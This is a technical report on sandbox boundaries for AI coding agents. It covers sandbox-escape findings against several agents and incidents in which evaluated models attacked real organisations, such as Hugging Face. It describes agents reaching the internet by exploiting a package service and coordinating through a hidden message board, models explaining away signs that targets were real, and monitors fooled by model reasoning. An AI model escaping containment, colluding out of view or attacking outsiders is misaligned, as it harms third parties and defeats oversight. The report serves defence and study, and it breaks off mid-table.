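Claude Code's optional sandbox fails open by default, but on macOS Codex refuses to run a command if the sandbox cannot enforce the chosen policy. On Linux and Windows, it refuses policies that the available mechanism does not support.

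Permission profiles, a newer system still in beta, combine file and network rules under one name. A profile can make a workspace writable while denying access to particular files in it, and Codex rejects rules whose relative paths lead outside the workspace. Users can't combine profiles with the older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains the older mode setting, Codex normally uses the older settings instead of the user's default profile. A forgotten line in another file can therefore make Codex ignore the profile. An administrator can prevent this by specifying which profiles are allowed.

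Neither system governs everything Codex does. MCP servers, browser tools and commands approved to run outside the sandbox have separate controls. If a user turns on network access, connections are unrestricted unless the user also configures a list of destinations.

### Changing the reviewer without moving the boundary

Approval requests go to the user by default, but users can send eligible ones to a second AI agent instead. OpenAI calls this Auto-review. In the ChatGPT desktop app, the choices are asking the user, Auto-review and full access. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of the permissions page, states that changing the reviewer does not widen the sandbox.

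*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this worked inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. In manual mode, Codex would have interrupted the user for all 720.

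The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or making irreversible changes. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code or send data out, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer and warn against treating it as a guarantee. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

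Auto-review covers only actions that need approval, so it depends on Codex setting the sandbox boundary correctly. With the 2025 flaw, the change to folder B would probably not have reached this reviewer either.

Users can also write rules that let commands that begin a certain way run outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command that starts with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals. The user had chosen that exception, so it came from a trusted source, but the sandbox would not have confined anything the second copy did.

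OpenAI's configuration for its own staff permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes and adds a general development folder to the writable area. Codex can therefore change other projects in that folder without asking.

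## Four coding agents: files written inside the sandbox and run outside it

An agent can reach the rest of the computer even when its sandbox has the right boundary. In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven findings on four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, the agent stayed inside its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox then ran, according to Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, an article for school technology staff.

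| Product | What the agent could write or reach | What acted outside the sandbox | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | hook settings in the project | Cursor's hook feature | version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | a Git folder under an unusual name | Cursor's Git extension | version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | the project's own copy of Python | the editor's Python extension | version 3.1.2 |
| Codex CLI | Git settings | Git | version 0.95.0 |
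| Antigravity | an automatic task for the editor | the editor's task runner | none listed |
| Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | the control service of Docker, a program that runs software in containers | Docker | version 3.0.0 for Cursor; disputed for the others |
| Antigravity | the macOS app launcher | the launcher | none listed |

In each of the first five findings, the agent wrote a file that another program later used. In the Docker finding, the agent sent requests to a service already running outside the sandbox. The last finding is an ordinary sandbox defect, because Antigravity's macOS profile started by allowing everything.

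### Why limits on the agent don't cover its output

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a project's tests working. The project's README contains a planted instruction, and the agent follows it by adding a line to a settings file in the project folder. The sandbox allows the edit because the folder is the agent's workspace. Later, the developer's editor loads the settings and starts the program named in the new line. The editor has the developer's full access, so the program can read or delete files that the agent could not.

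The sandbox's limits do not apply to the editor because the agent did not start it. Pillar describes a developer's computer as a set of "trust handoffs, not a single process tree". A Permit covered the agent's write, but no decision point checked whether the agent was allowed to run a command through the editor. The editor becomes a confused deputy, using the developer's authority to carry out somebody else's instruction.

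The delay between writing the file and running it also makes the problem harder to notice. Cursor ran the planted hook when the agent's turn ended, and Antigravity's editor ran its task the next time someone opened the project. If a harness had asked for approval when the agent wrote the file, the user would have seen only a small change to a settings file.

A harness can't forbid agents from writing any file that might later run, because developers use coding agents to write code. But it can apply different rules to files that programs load automatically and files that a developer chooses to run, perhaps after reading them. Pillar's findings mostly concern files that load automatically.

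Pillar overstates the problem when it argues, in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". The sandbox would still stop a mistaken command to delete a folder elsewhere on the disk, but it gives much less protection against someone who knows which files the surrounding programs load.

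### Four patterns

The Next Web reports that Pillar sorted the findings into four patterns:

- An incomplete denylist protects the dangerous files and routes that its authors knew about and misses others.
- Workspace configuration acts as code when a program takes commands from a settings file in the project.
- A harness trusts a command by name although some of its options can change files.
- A privileged local service outside the sandbox does work for the agent with more access than the agent has.

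An earlier vulnerability in Cursor followed the first pattern. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), a February notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes how an agent could write to Git settings that Cursor had not properly protected. Git would then run commands from those settings outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5. The attack Pillar later found bypassed protection of the usual Git folder because Git also accepts folders with other names.

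The hook finding shows why such lists are hard to complete. Cursor ran hooks from a settings file named for Claude, a competitor's product, so someone who protected only Cursor's own settings files would have missed it. Miner notes that as tools adopt each other's conventions, more files can trigger commands, and nobody is responsible for the whole list.

The security company Cymulate had described a similar method earlier in the year, according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*. Pillar's contribution was to find it in products from several vendors.

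### How the vendors responded

Cursor fixed all four problems that affected it. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), published on June 15, covers the hook flaw and rates its severity 8.5 out of 10 (high). Before version 3.0.0, Cursor could run the hook commands without asking the user for approval. Two more records followed on August 11, both rated 7.7. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) covers the Python flaw, which Cursor fixed in version 3.1.2. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) covers Cursor's part of the Docker flaw, which could give an agent access to the user's whole home directory. That flaw required Docker Desktop and a companion tool on the same Mac.

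OpenAI fixed the command that Codex had trusted by name and paid Pillar a bounty. Accounts differ on whether the Docker flaw was fixed. Techzine reported in July that it had been resolved, without distinguishing between the three products. Miner, writing in December, says that OpenAI classed the report as informational and that the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation. Miner's account is later and more specific, and of the three products, only Cursor has a public vulnerability record for its fix. Updates may therefore not have fixed the flaw for people who use Codex or Gemini CLI alongside Docker.

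Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that the flaws were hard to exploit because an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusted a malicious repository. In December, Miner found that Pillar's posts still reported no fix for either flaw, and advised schools to check Google's current status before approving Antigravity for students.

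Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is the everyday risk that coding agents introduce. Google's condition does make any single attack less likely to work, but Pillar has the better argument, because a developer can trust a project's authors without having read every dependency, bug report and proposed change that the agent will read. The score of 8.5 for Cursor's hook flaw already accounts for some user involvement, so Google seems to disagree with Cursor's assessors about how much that involvement should reduce the rating.

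### The pattern returned in Codex

On September 1, OpenAI published four more advisories for Codex. Three concern Git commands that Codex ran itself, outside the sandbox it uses for the model's commands. A coding agent needs to track which files have changed and which branch is in use, and it usually runs Git to find out. Git reads settings stored with the repository, and some of these can specify a program for Git to run.

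CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, describes how Codex collected this information without disabling one such setting. If a user opened a repository prepared by an attacker, Git could start the attacker's program with the user's full access and no approval prompt. An ordinary Git clone does not copy these settings, so the attacker would have to deliver the repository in another way that keeps them.

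OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Codex's desktop app, where the user only had to open the folder, without sending the model anything. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) concerns Git hooks, which are programs that Git runs at certain points. The desktop app's automated Git operations trusted the hook location set by the repository. The second of these three flaws has a severity of 9.8 and the other two have 7.3, although all three require the user to open a prepared repository.

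The fourth advisory describes another case of trusting a command too readily. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), Codex's safety check interpreted some commands differently from PowerShell and wrongly classed them as safe. Codex could then, without asking, run a Git command that wrote files. Entrants in the Pwn2Own hacking contest found the flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) records that OpenAI learned of it on June 2 and issued an update.

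### The dispute over Claude Cowork

A virtual machine gives an agent a separate operating system, so programs on the user's computer are less likely to load the agent's files by accident. Anthropic used one for Cowork, which does office tasks for people who may not be able to judge a shell command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains that only the user's chosen folder and a Claude settings folder were visible inside the virtual machine. If Claude misbehaved, the damage should be limited to what the user had shared.

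On July 1, the security company Armadin described a way to bypass Cowork's isolation on Windows. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Armadin could run commands with full administrative rights in the virtual machine, escape the sandbox inside it and remove the network restrictions. Armadin had reported this to Anthropic on March 20, and Anthropic replied four days later that the finding did not qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host, the user's computer.

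Anthropic's reasoning follows from the virtual machine's purpose, which was to protect the host from Claude. Armadin's attack began on the host and ended in the virtual machine, so it did not show that Claude could get out. An attacker who can run programs as the user can normally already read the user's files, and so gains little by breaking into a virtual machine that holds only some of them.

Armadin was concerned with how else that attacker could use the virtual machine. Security products on the host have difficulty monitoring activity inside it, and most office workers did not previously have a virtual machine on their computers. Armadin, which sells an attack simulation platform, recommends uninstalling Claude Desktop where nobody needs Cowork. Anthropic concedes that the isolation containing Claude also keeps out intrusion detection software, and that the logs it offers administrators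 are not the same as live monitoring.

Armadin also objected to the design of the Windows service that passed commands to the virtual machine. The service was supposed to keep each client program within its own session, but it only checked that the client came from Anthropic and then relied on the client to stay within that session. The 2025 version of Codex had the same weakness, because it let the model influence its own sandbox boundary.

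The two companies were therefore judging different boundaries. Anthropic was right that the report did not demonstrate an escape by the agent. But the service still failed to enforce a limit it was built to enforce, even though Anthropic called the report out of scope. Anthropic's precondition is also easier to meet than it sounds, because Cowork runs local MCP servers on the host. A malicious server would already have code running there, though it could also do a lot of harm without entering the virtual machine.

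Later in July, researchers reported a different flaw on Macs that did let an attacker cross from the virtual machine to the host. Lovejoy (2026), in *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, had full access to all files*, reports that an attacker could read and write files anywhere on the Mac and reach login credentials. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) identifies the researchers as Accomplish AI. About half a million users had exposed sessions, and some were still vulnerable on July 27. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, describes Anthropic's response as a partial mitigation. Anthropic's answer to Armadin would not justify dismissing this finding, because the virtual machine was there to protect the Mac's other files.

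Cowork had also leaked data while its network filter was working as designed. Anthropic describes a report in which hidden instructions in a user's file led Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The filter allowed the connection because Cowork needs that service to function. Anthropic concluded that allowing a destination also allows every function available there. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

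### Protecting files, asking for trust and separating machines

The most direct defence against planted settings is to stop the agent from writing them, as Codex does with its read-only folders. An agent seldom needs to change those files to do its work, but a denylist like this can miss files that other tools load. Blocking writes also doesn't protect against settings that arrive with a repository, as in OpenAI's September advisories. In those cases, the program that reads the settings has to ignore the dangerous ones.

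Local services such as Docker need a separate rule. Programs commonly reach them through Unix sockets. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that when a user turns on the network proxy in Codex, commands can use only the Unix sockets the user has listed. Unlike the protected folders, this list follows Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

A harness shows a trust prompt to ask the user whether a project may supply settings and commands, so the prompt has to appear before the harness reads them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code acted on a project's contents before the user had consented. In the most direct case, a developer who opened a repository to review someone's changes would have run a hook that an attacker had put there. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before parsing or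 running anything from the project.

The prompt still covers the project only as it was when the user answered. If the agent changes a settings file an hour later, the earlier answer doesn't cover the new contents. A harness could ask again whenever such a file changes, much as Jing's gate ties each approval to a file's contents. That would catch more of these changes, but it would add prompts for users who already approve most of what they see.

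Running the agent on a separate machine removes many of the trusted programs from its surroundings. Codex's cloud version runs in containers managed by OpenAI, with no access to the user's computer. Setup can use the network and secrets such as passwords, but Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts and by default keeps the agent offline.

Anthropic has moved Cowork the same way. In September, it merged Cowork with its chat product (*Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*). Since October 6, new Cowork tasks on Pro and Max plans have run in Anthropic's cloud, and *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* (Legouge, 2026) notes that users can no longer choose to keep them on their own computer. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Rieseberg gives mostly practical reasons, such as battery use and work stopping when a laptop closes. Each session also gets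 its own sandbox. When the cloud machine needs a file from the user's device, the desktop app fetches it, so protecting local files now depends on that app.

Running an agent on a separate machine does not protect what the user sends there. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61613* (2026) describes a flaw in Cursor's cloud agents that let a hostile web page run code inside a session and reach its files and credentials, including GitHub access tokens. Cursor fixed the flaw on March 31 by requiring authentication for the component involved. The user's laptop was not at risk, but an attacker can use a stolen token from anywhere. Most developers also eventually download the code the agent writes and run it on their own computers, where the cloud machine's limits no longer apply.

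## Anthropic's evaluations: a stated network boundary that nothing enforced

Running an agent on a separate machine contains it only if the machine's network connections are also closed. In some of its 2026 cybersecurity tests, Anthropic believed the internet connection was closed and told the model so in the prompt, but it was open. Claude models used it to break into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

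The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses them to find out what an attacker could do with a model, so it switches off the filters that block cyberattacks in its released products. With the filters off, the network boundary was the main protection for people outside the test.

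Another company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies but does not explain what each had assumed. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

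### What the sentence in the prompt could do

Anthropic had decided that the model should have no internet access, and the environment's network configuration was the enforcement point for that decision. Anthropic stated the rule in the prompt, but only the model received it; no firewall or proxy did. When the model opened a connection to an outside server, nothing on the route checked the connection against the rule.

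An instruction in a CLAUDE.md file has the same limitation, but it at least tells the model what not to do, whereas "You have no internet access" doesn't forbid anything. A model that then finds a working connection could conclude that the statement is wrong, but the statement gives it more reason to think that the connection is simulated and part of the exercise. The statement could therefore make a model less cautious on the real internet than it would otherwise have been. The prompts also did not limit where the model could look for the flag, so it had no list of permitted targets to check against.

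As Saltzer and Schroeder warned, a mistake that allows too much is easy to miss. The open connection caused no errors, and neither company noticed it until Anthropic reviewed the records.

The open route to the internet also differed between exercises. In one, the model's container had a direct connection. In another, the model reached the internet through the target machines, so testing only the model's machine would have missed that route.

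### The review and the four incidents

Anthropic began its review on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its own cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. Anthropic initially reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

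That search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

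| Model | Runs | Consequences for outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | took credentials and user data from one company and deleted a user account | the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | the session timed out |
| internal research model | 1 | broke into one company's application and downloaded files | the model recognised a real company and stopped |
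| early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | took control of a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's details | the model used up its token budget |

For Opus 4.7, the ending and the account deletion in the table come from the most aggressive of the four runs. All four reached the same company, whose name was very similar to the fictional target's. Anthropic said in July that this incident had the most serious impact. Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and PyPI removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Other people's defences and, to some extent, luck limited the damage, since nothing in the test environment would have kept ordinary users from installing the package.

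Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching even a few of the runs would have had time to stop them. However, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

In three of the incidents, the model looked beyond its intended target after failing to complete the exercise as intended. Opus 4.7 had attacked the target for most of its session without finding the flag. The internal model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it. Because of a misconfiguration, Anthropic's harness did not carry out the model's decision to stop. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the session, and eventually went looking for other machines. Anthropic later replayed the internal model's run with a working way to end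 the task and a promise of no penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target.

### How the models treated signs that the systems were real

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. To test whether the evidence supported that conclusion, Anthropic showed the results of the model's tool calls one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of a real system in only about 1% of its actions.

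Anthropic also replayed the run from chosen points with altered evidence. In replays from just before the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that the target might be real about 11% of the time. Stronger signs of a real system raised that share to 88%, but the model still went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of the replays with that statement, it searched for a simulated place to publish instead.

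The internal research model spent much longer on the question, ran tests, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It had read 31% of the evidence from that period as pointing to the real internet, while a fresh copy of the model read 66% of it that way. Later it came across a company's name, recognised the company as real and stopped without prompting. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model was the newest of the three then known to be involved. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A model with many such moments might still stop eventually, but the original run is poor evidence that newer models will reliably stop.

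Opus 4.7 had no trouble telling that the company was real. Asked at different points in the run, it identified the company as real 89% of the time and claimed to have permission to access its systems 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. Its behaviour followed the question of permission:

| Information added to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
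|---|---|
| none | 69% |
| a record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it reading only |
| a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated either. It treated the machines it found as part of the exercise and mentioned that they might belong to someone else in only 1% of its recorded reasoning. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

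Removing the false sentence about the internet from the prompt might have helped the two models that wrongly concluded they were in a simulation. It would have done little for Opus 4.7, which had already identified the company as real but had not been told which systems it was allowed to attack.

### Two explanations of the cause

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment (its disposition to act as its developers intend). The models had been given a false account of their surroundings and a task that consisted of attacking things, and Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable for them to believe that what they found was simulated. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still described an operational failure but added two faults in the models, motivated reasoning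 (interpreting evidence so as to keep a convenient belief) and recklessness (a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task). In the September report, which renames the first fault biased reasoning, Anthropic admits that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude wrote.

Good evidence supports the operational explanation. All four incidents happened in environments built by one partner, and Anthropic still thinks none would have happened if those environments had been isolated as intended. The prompts were wrong about the network and gave no scope, one fictional target had a real company's name, and some exercises could no longer be solved. When Anthropic stated clearly in the replays that a system was real or off limits, the models mostly left it alone.

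The argument that the models were at fault is based on how they treated the evidence they had. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system that the original had explained away. Anthropic also found that models behaved differently in similar situations. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to real systems, because the program running the simulation was meant to draw out bad behaviour and the models that concluded they were in a simulation were right. Some models also tried to cross boundaries during ordinary software tasks. When a task could not be finished without crossing a simulated sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while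 Mythos 5.1 never tried.

Anthropic also found that training may have contributed. It had prepared a few deliberately impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the version without them, which employees found more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. A later version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This result does not establish a root cause, and Anthropic says it has not found one.

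The two explanations are compatible, since the operational one covers how the models could reach outside systems and the other covers why they attacked them. The operational explanation matters more for harness design. An isolated network would have protected the outside organisations from all four models, including those that reasoned badly, so their safety would not have depended on improving each model's reasoning.

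So far, the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which is investigating its own models. It signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, but METR had published no report on the incidents by early December. METR's autumn publications about Anthropic cover other questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the risk report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how far AI speeds up the company's research.

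### A test with internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident with Mythos 5 in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of those ten runs, out of 43 it did in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the code's reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

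AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, as intended, and no agent tried to break out. But nobody had turned the intended purpose of the internet connection into a rule. The prompt did not forbid using it against outsiders, and the network controls did not limit where the agents could connect. AISI therefore enforced a policy that was too broad. Anthropic's policy was sound but nothing enforced it, so checking that the sandbox was configured as planned would have caught Anthropic's error but not AISI's.

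The institute found its problem much faster than Anthropic, whose earliest incident had gone unnoticed since January. On July 28, three days after the first action, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The team caught this through general security monitoring, not a system built to watch the evaluation.

AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so operators' mistaken belief that it was closed cannot be the whole explanation for this kind of behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for calling its targets simulated. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies'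 models showed similar but less pronounced behaviour. The task itself may have contributed, because some of AISI's prompts were misconfigured in a way that led the agent to think it could not succeed within the rules.

### Checking isolation and blocking calls

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced safeguards to commit to practices that Anthropic also follows.

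By default, each evaluation now has to run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. Evaluators have to verify this isolation before every evaluation, whereas at Irregular it was wrongly assumed. Before starting a series of runs, they are also supposed to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. They must confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents whose target doesn't work tend to look for another one.

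Anthropic added a second enforcement point for its own evaluations. A classifier checks for attempts to escape the environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the tool call before it runs, alerts a person and, unlike auto mode, ends the task immediately. Partners must also monitor runs continuously, using a monitor that is given the exercise's scope and can end any run that goes outside it.

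The wording of prompts has changed too. Each prompt should list the targets, actions and networks in scope, and should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction remains correct if someone leaves a connection open, and it gives a model that discovers the connection a reason not to use it.

A stated boundary is still only text addressed to a model. In one experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into replays of the Mythos 5 incident. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. An instruction present from the start might work better than one added in the middle of an attack, but the original run went on for more than 1,800 actions, and an early instruction may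 lose its influence over a run that long.

Anthropic also tested its monitors on the first three incidents. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic does not use auto mode's classifier in these evaluations because it would flag too much legitimate activity. The classifier would have denied 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal model. Anthropic suspects that the internal model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise.

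A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. It had read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This supports the decision to withhold Claude's explanations from auto mode's classifier. But the monitor caught the internal model's incident only because it read reasoning in which the model recognised the harm. A monitor without access to the reasoning may therefore miss harm that the actions alone do not reveal.

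AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes similar changes that AISI made before resuming most of its evaluations at the end of September. It tightened its internet controls, began monitoring evaluations as they run and revised their design. In a later post, AISI (2026) says that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Closing the network entirely is the easiest way to meet this requirement, but some evaluations need a connection. For those, Anthropic plans to work out with each evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope.

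## OpenAI's evaluations: a network boundary with one permitted route

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests needed a connection too, because agents often have to install software to do their tasks. OpenAI kept the agents off the internet and let them connect only to an internal service that supplied software packages. In July 2026, agents exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Agents in Anthropic's tests didn't have to exploit a flaw to reach the internet, because the route was open.

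OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report released with it on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, mainly covers what the agents did between July 7 and 13. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of the network controls comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

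### One exception to isolation

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python, and controlled the container's network connections separately. The tests behind the incident used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Like Anthropic, OpenAI ran these tests with its cyberattack filters off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

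The package service was JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. When an agent requests a package, a service of this kind returns its stored copy. If it has none, it downloads the package from a public collection, stores it and passes it on, so the agent never has to contact the public internet. OpenAI chose this arrangement to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable. Some other workloads could also read web content through a centrally controlled cache.

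### Why the package service was part of the boundary

Agents could connect to the package service, and the service could connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked agents from connecting directly to the internet, but did not limit the service's own connections to genuine package requests. That limit depended on the service's code, so the service was an enforcement point regardless of why OpenAI had installed it.

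On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its container tried to connect to the internet directly. According to OpenAI, the outbound network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then reached the internet through the package service.

As an enforcement point, the service had to meet Anderson's standard of being tamper-proof and small enough to analyse, which a package manager is poorly suited to do. Artifactory handles several kinds of package, accepts plugins and has its own user accounts and administrators, and an agent can probe the code behind all of these features for mistakes. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

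The service also became a confused deputy. It had internet access only to download packages, but flaws in it let agents use that access to send other requests.

The rule that agents should work alone failed because they shared one copy of Artifactory, which METR understands was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent could notice other agents' downloads and leave text where they would find it. In May, agents did this using the ordinary credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. No component on that route checked for communication, so even a package manager with no security flaws would have carried the messages.

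A read-only store of packages, downloaded in advance and cut off from the internet, would have closed both routes. But someone would have had to predict which packages the agents needed, and a missing one could have stopped legitimate work.

### Warnings before the intrusion

The agents' misuse of the package service began in training, before the ExploitGym runs. On May 8, an agent that could not reach the linked documents it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to get internet access through the service. It failed, but left a file there. On May 12, another agent left a note on the service asking others to upload a file it lacked. More agents found such notes the next day and added their own, creating what OpenAI describes as a message board. Agents could now communicate through the service, though it did not yet give them internet access.

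By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and both parts of the policy had now failed. Around the same time, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some instances of disallowed internet access.

The web cache was intended for fetching web content, but it could also be used to change other people's accounts. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research workload used it to create material on Hugging Face's site with other people's publicly exposed credentials. OpenAI has found no connection between this incident and the July attack.

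On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service, which was then no longer tamper-proof because the agents it was supposed to limit could change it. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. They may have been less alarmed because scanning and break-ins are roughly what a cybersecurity test is meant to produce. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this episode among several warnings that the company failed to act on.

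The agents' activity eventually overloaded the service, which went down late on July 4. Responders found an unauthorised user account and configuration changes that pointed to an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. They also stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions they knew of and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

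OpenAI had repaired the known flaws, but agents could still send requests to the service, and the service could still reach the internet. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but another succeeded early on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. The outage had shown that agents could take over the component that enforced the boundary, and the repair depended on their not finding another flaw in that component.

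According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to the outage did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had observed some of it in May. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its summary from the same day that they "should have".

### The intrusion and its discovery

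| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service and start new message boards |
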